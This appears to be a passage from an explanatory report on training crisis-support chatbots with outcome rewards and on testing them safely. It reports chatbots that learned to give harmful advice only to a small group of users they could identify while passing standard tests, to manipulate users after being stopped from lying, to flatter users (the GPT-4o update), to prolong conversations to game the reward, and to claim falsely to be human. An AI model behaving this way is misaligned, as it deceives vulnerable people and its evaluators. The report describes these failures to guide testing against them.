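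Not all real users would reward that, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users easy to please in this way. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the behavior, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better. But in a separate booking task, a chatbot that could no longer lie about failed bookings learned to talk people out of booking instead.

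These users were programs that the researchers designed to reward bad advice, so we can't infer from the experiment how often real training would go wrong this way. Developers can still test for this failure. If 2% of texters get harmful replies, their conversations hardly affect an average rating, but a reviewer who reads 150 randomly chosen conversations has a 95% chance of reading at least one of theirs. Developers can also give the chatbot pairs of simulated texters who differ only in how dependent they are on it, and check whether the advice changes.

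A milder case involved real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive response from users. OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage, and the trial with early users couldn't make up for this because it relied partly on the same ratings as the training.

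Asking texters "Did you find this conversation helpful?" is very close to giving them a thumbs-up button. Answers to a question about suicidal feelings are harder to influence with flattery, but a texter who answers minutes after a pleasant chat may still be reporting how pleasant the chat was.

A chatbot can also keep people talking for too long, and disengagement labels could encourage this. Suppose that training conversations stop after 30 messages and that the chatbot gets a reward of 1 unless the texter has disengaged. After 20 messages the texter is ready to go. If the chatbot says goodbye, there is a 90% chance that the texter answers and the conversation counts as closed, so the expected reward is 0.90. If it asks another easy question instead, the texter replies 99% of the time. Five such questions take the conversation to the limit, with an expected reward of

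0.99⁵ = 0.95

The chatbot therefore learns to keep every conversation going. A reward model trained on real transcripts could also favor longer conversations, because those that reach closure tend to be longer. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil avoided this by pairing conversations of equal length. Rewarding only an actual closure would remove the incentive in the example, but the chatbot might then hurry people to a goodbye before asking about suicide. The developer should track conversation length throughout training and include simulated texters who write that they have to leave.

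Over weeks, talking to an AI may lead people to turn less to each other. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who talked about personal matters became more inclined to take such matters to an AI and less inclined to take them to a person. Those assigned to other topics showed no such shift. The shift occurred without any deliberate attempt to win people over, and it may be welcome for someone who has nobody to talk to. But crisis counselors often ask whom the texter could confide in, and a label collected at the end of the conversation doesn't record whether the texter later confided in that person.

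### The same words from a machine

Every outcome label in the archives comes from a conversation with a human counselor. A chatbot could send the same messages as a good counselor and get a different outcome, because the texter knows they aren't talking to a person.

Experiments on whether people value support less when they think it comes from an AI usually keep the words the same and change the stated author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. People who believed a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. In a smaller experiment, *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, about 110 people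 talked to the same counseling chatbot. Those who thought it was human rated its support at 7.12 on average, compared with 6.34 among those who knew it was an AI, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a much smaller effect. In the study, 641 people rated advice for someone facing a breakup. The AI-written advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for overall quality when readers thought a human had written it and 3.91 when they thought an AI had, a difference too small to meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Both scores were higher than the 3.64 for human-written advice labeled as human. These readers were judging advice to a stranger, which may be why they cared less about its source than people who had shared their own troubles.

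Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that how people rate a conversation with an AI depends on whether they wanted one. They asked people whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with an AI or another person, then assigned a partner at random. The 944 people in the analysis knew which kind of partner they had. Those who preferred an AI and got one rated the conversation much higher than those who talked to a person did. Those who preferred a person but got an AI rated the conversation about the same as a human one, except that they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic in both cases. However, the human partners were untrained strangers, so the AI would compare less favorably with a crisis counselor.

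People who contact a crisis service have usually asked for a person. In Shah and colleagues' data, 250 of the 1,157 texters who suspected AI said they wanted a human, and two said they would prefer an AI. When counselors reassured texters, for example by telling them they were not texting with an AI, 55% became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. When counselors changed the subject instead, about half of the texters kept pressing, left or became frustrated.

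Some of the most successful replies assure texters that the counselor is human. A chatbot that imitates successful conversations will learn to say the same, and training on outcomes will reinforce the lie. Developers need to remove such lines from the training data, write honest replacements, and check that the chatbot admits to being an AI however often a simulated texter asks. No one knows whether an honest answer keeps people in the conversation, because the archives contain no examples of one.

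Developers can find out how far the old labels apply only by collecting new ones from people who know they are talking to an AI. If the reward model predicts that 72% of the chatbot's conversations will reach closure and only 60% do, the 12-point gap is a rough estimate of how much the closure rate fell because the speaker is an AI and because the chatbot differs from human counselors in other ways. It would be wrong to raise the rate by hiding from people that they are talking to an AI.

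### Errors that fall on some groups

Average accuracy can hide the fact that a model hardly works for one group. Suppose it predicts outcomes correctly for 57% of a group that makes up 6% of texters, and for 74% of all other texters. Its overall accuracy is still 73%.

A classifier identified roughly 6% of the texts in Gong and colleagues' study as African American Language. The researchers warn that their emotion model's labels for these texts are probably unreliable. A reward model with the same fault could reward a chatbot as if it had calmed people who were still in despair.

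The most direct test is to report accuracy separately for each group. Estimating a group's accuracy to within about five percentage points takes 300 to 400 labeled conversations from that group, so a random test set would need 5,000 or more to include enough from a group of this size. Race, age and gender are also missing for most texters who skip the survey. In an easier test that needs no demographic data, speakers of a dialect rewrite a few hundred messages in that dialect without changing the meaning, and the developer checks whether the model's scores change.

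The type of error matters too. A model that overestimates one group's distress will make the chatbot ask too many questions, while one that underestimates it may stop the chatbot from asking about suicide at all. Equal accuracy across groups wouldn't fix biased labels either, because a model can predict biased survey answers perfectly.

Groups may also react differently to an AI. In Shah and colleagues' study, the texters who suspected their counselor was an AI were disproportionately male (39%, compared with 29% of all texters) and aged 18 to 24. If young men are the most likely to leave once they learn a counselor isn't human, a chatbot with good average results could still lose a group with a high risk of suicide.

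### An order of testing

The safest approach is to start with tests that can't hurt anyone and involve texters only after the model has passed them.

| Test | Reason to stop and fix the model |
|---|---|
| Predicting outcomes for unseen counselors, years and groups | Accuracy close to chance for any of them |
| Blind review by clinicians | Any dangerous reply, or worse ratings than before outcome training |
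| Simulated texters | Flattery, clinging to people who want to leave, or denying that it is an AI |
| Counselor training, then suggestions to counselors | Counselors pass on bad suggestions, or texters do worse |
| Randomized trial | Harm passes a limit set in advance |

In the blind review, clinicians compare replies to the same messages without knowing which came from a counselor, the original model or the model trained on outcomes. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) used blind ratings in a pilot experiment on AI-written text for online cognitive behavioral therapy. Hiding the source keeps clinicians' opinions of AI out of their ratings, but it also means the review can't show how texters will react to the AI label. The review is also too small to rule out rare dangerous conversations. If clinicians find none in 300, as many as one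 in 100 conversations could still be dangerous. Before anyone outside the service sees the replies, the developer should also check them for passages copied from real transcripts.

Simulated texters can produce rare situations that a few hundred real conversations might not include, such as someone who mentions a method only in the fortieth message. The developer should use a different simulator from the one used in training, or the chatbot may pass by exploiting quirks it learned from the first one. General benchmarks missed the harmful behavior that Williams and colleagues found, which is a reason to test on the same kinds of conversation as in training. Good results with simulated texters are still only weak evidence that real people would feel better.

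Next, the model can help train counselors, for example by commenting on their replies to simulated texters. Its mistakes at this stage reach a trainee and a supervisor instead of someone in crisis. After that, it can suggest replies in real conversations, with a counselor deciding what to send.

In a trial by Sharma and colleagues, TalkLife volunteers all received basic empathy training and then wrote replies to ten real posts, with or without AI suggestions. On an automatic measure of empathy from 0 to 6, replies averaged 1.77 with suggestions and 1.48 without, a rise of nearly 20%. The rise was largest, at 39%, among volunteers who said they found it hard to write replies. Other TalkLife users preferred the replies written with AI help 46.9% of the time and those written without it 37.4% of the time. The researchers left out posts about suicide and self-harm, so the trial did not test suggestions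 in the conversations where a bad one would be most dangerous.

*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI tool in live use on the same Indian helpline. Since March 2025, counselors there have been able to ask the AI to draft a reply, which they can edit, send or discard. Of the 56 counselors who answered a survey, 55 found the tool helpful. But the researchers didn't measure how texters felt, and counselors had mixed opinions about using the tool in the most serious cases. One newer counselor said they could write a better reply themselves while waiting for the AI's draft.

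The edits are more informative than the survey. The researchers found that counselors made no substantial change in 70.5% of 94,209 messages. When they did make changes, they removed a question about 55% of the time and an expression of empathy 33% of the time, and added empathy in only about 7% of cases. Counselors apparently thought the drafts asked too many questions and expressed too much empathy. A developer could use these edits as preference ratings, since each one gives two versions of a reply to the same message, but they reflect the counselor's taste rather than the texter's outcome.

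The 70.5% figure is also a reason for caution about how much protection a human check provides. Many of those drafts may have been fine, but a tired counselor with three conversations open could let a bad one through. The service can measure this by slipping drafts with known mistakes into practice sessions and counting how many the counselors catch. More than half of the counselors interviewed also worried about losing their skills.

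Once a service trusts its counselors to catch mistakes, it can turn on the model's suggestions for randomly chosen shifts and compare texters' outcomes. Such a study is feasible, since Salmi and colleagues have run a randomized trial of real-time suggestions for helpline counselors. The study could also give the developer its first outcome data on replies that the new model wrote.

Only a randomized trial can show whether a chatbot that replies on its own helps people. Therabot, from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, was the first generative AI mental health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Heinz, Mackin and colleagues reported that trial in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025).

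A crisis service could randomly assign texters to two versions of a chatbot, one with outcome training and one without, since it can hardly leave a comparison group without help. A counselor would read along and could take over at any time. This would show what the outcome labels added. Only texters who have agreed to talk to an AI should take part, and given Shi and colleagues' results, the findings would apply only to people like them. Conversations that a counselor takes over should stay in their original group in the analysis, because removing them could make the version that needed more takeovers look better.

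The main outcome should also differ from the training label. If the developer trained the chatbot on "helpful" answers, the trial should measure suicidal feeling at the end and, for a random sample, a week later. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of texters who feel less suicidal would take about 1,600 answers in each group. At the 22.5% response rate in Gould and colleagues' survey, each group would need about 7,000 texters.

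Such a trial needs rules for stopping early. Deaths are far too rare to serve as the only warning, so the rules should also cover more common signs of harm. Suppose that 5% of texters normally feel more suicidal at the end of a conversation. The service could set a rule to pause the trial if at least 18 of the first 200 texters who answer report feeling more suicidal. A chatbot that kept the rate at 5% would trigger this rule about 1% of the time, and one that doubled the rate would trigger it about 70% of the time. A single message that encourages suicide or describes a method should stop the trial immediately.

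Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, to about 14% with five checks at the usual 5% level. That risk is reasonable when the aim is to catch harm early, but stopping because the chatbot seems to work should require much stronger evidence. An independent board should make both decisions. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update despite its own testers' doubts because users liked it, and a company whose texters rate its chatbot highly would face the same temptation.
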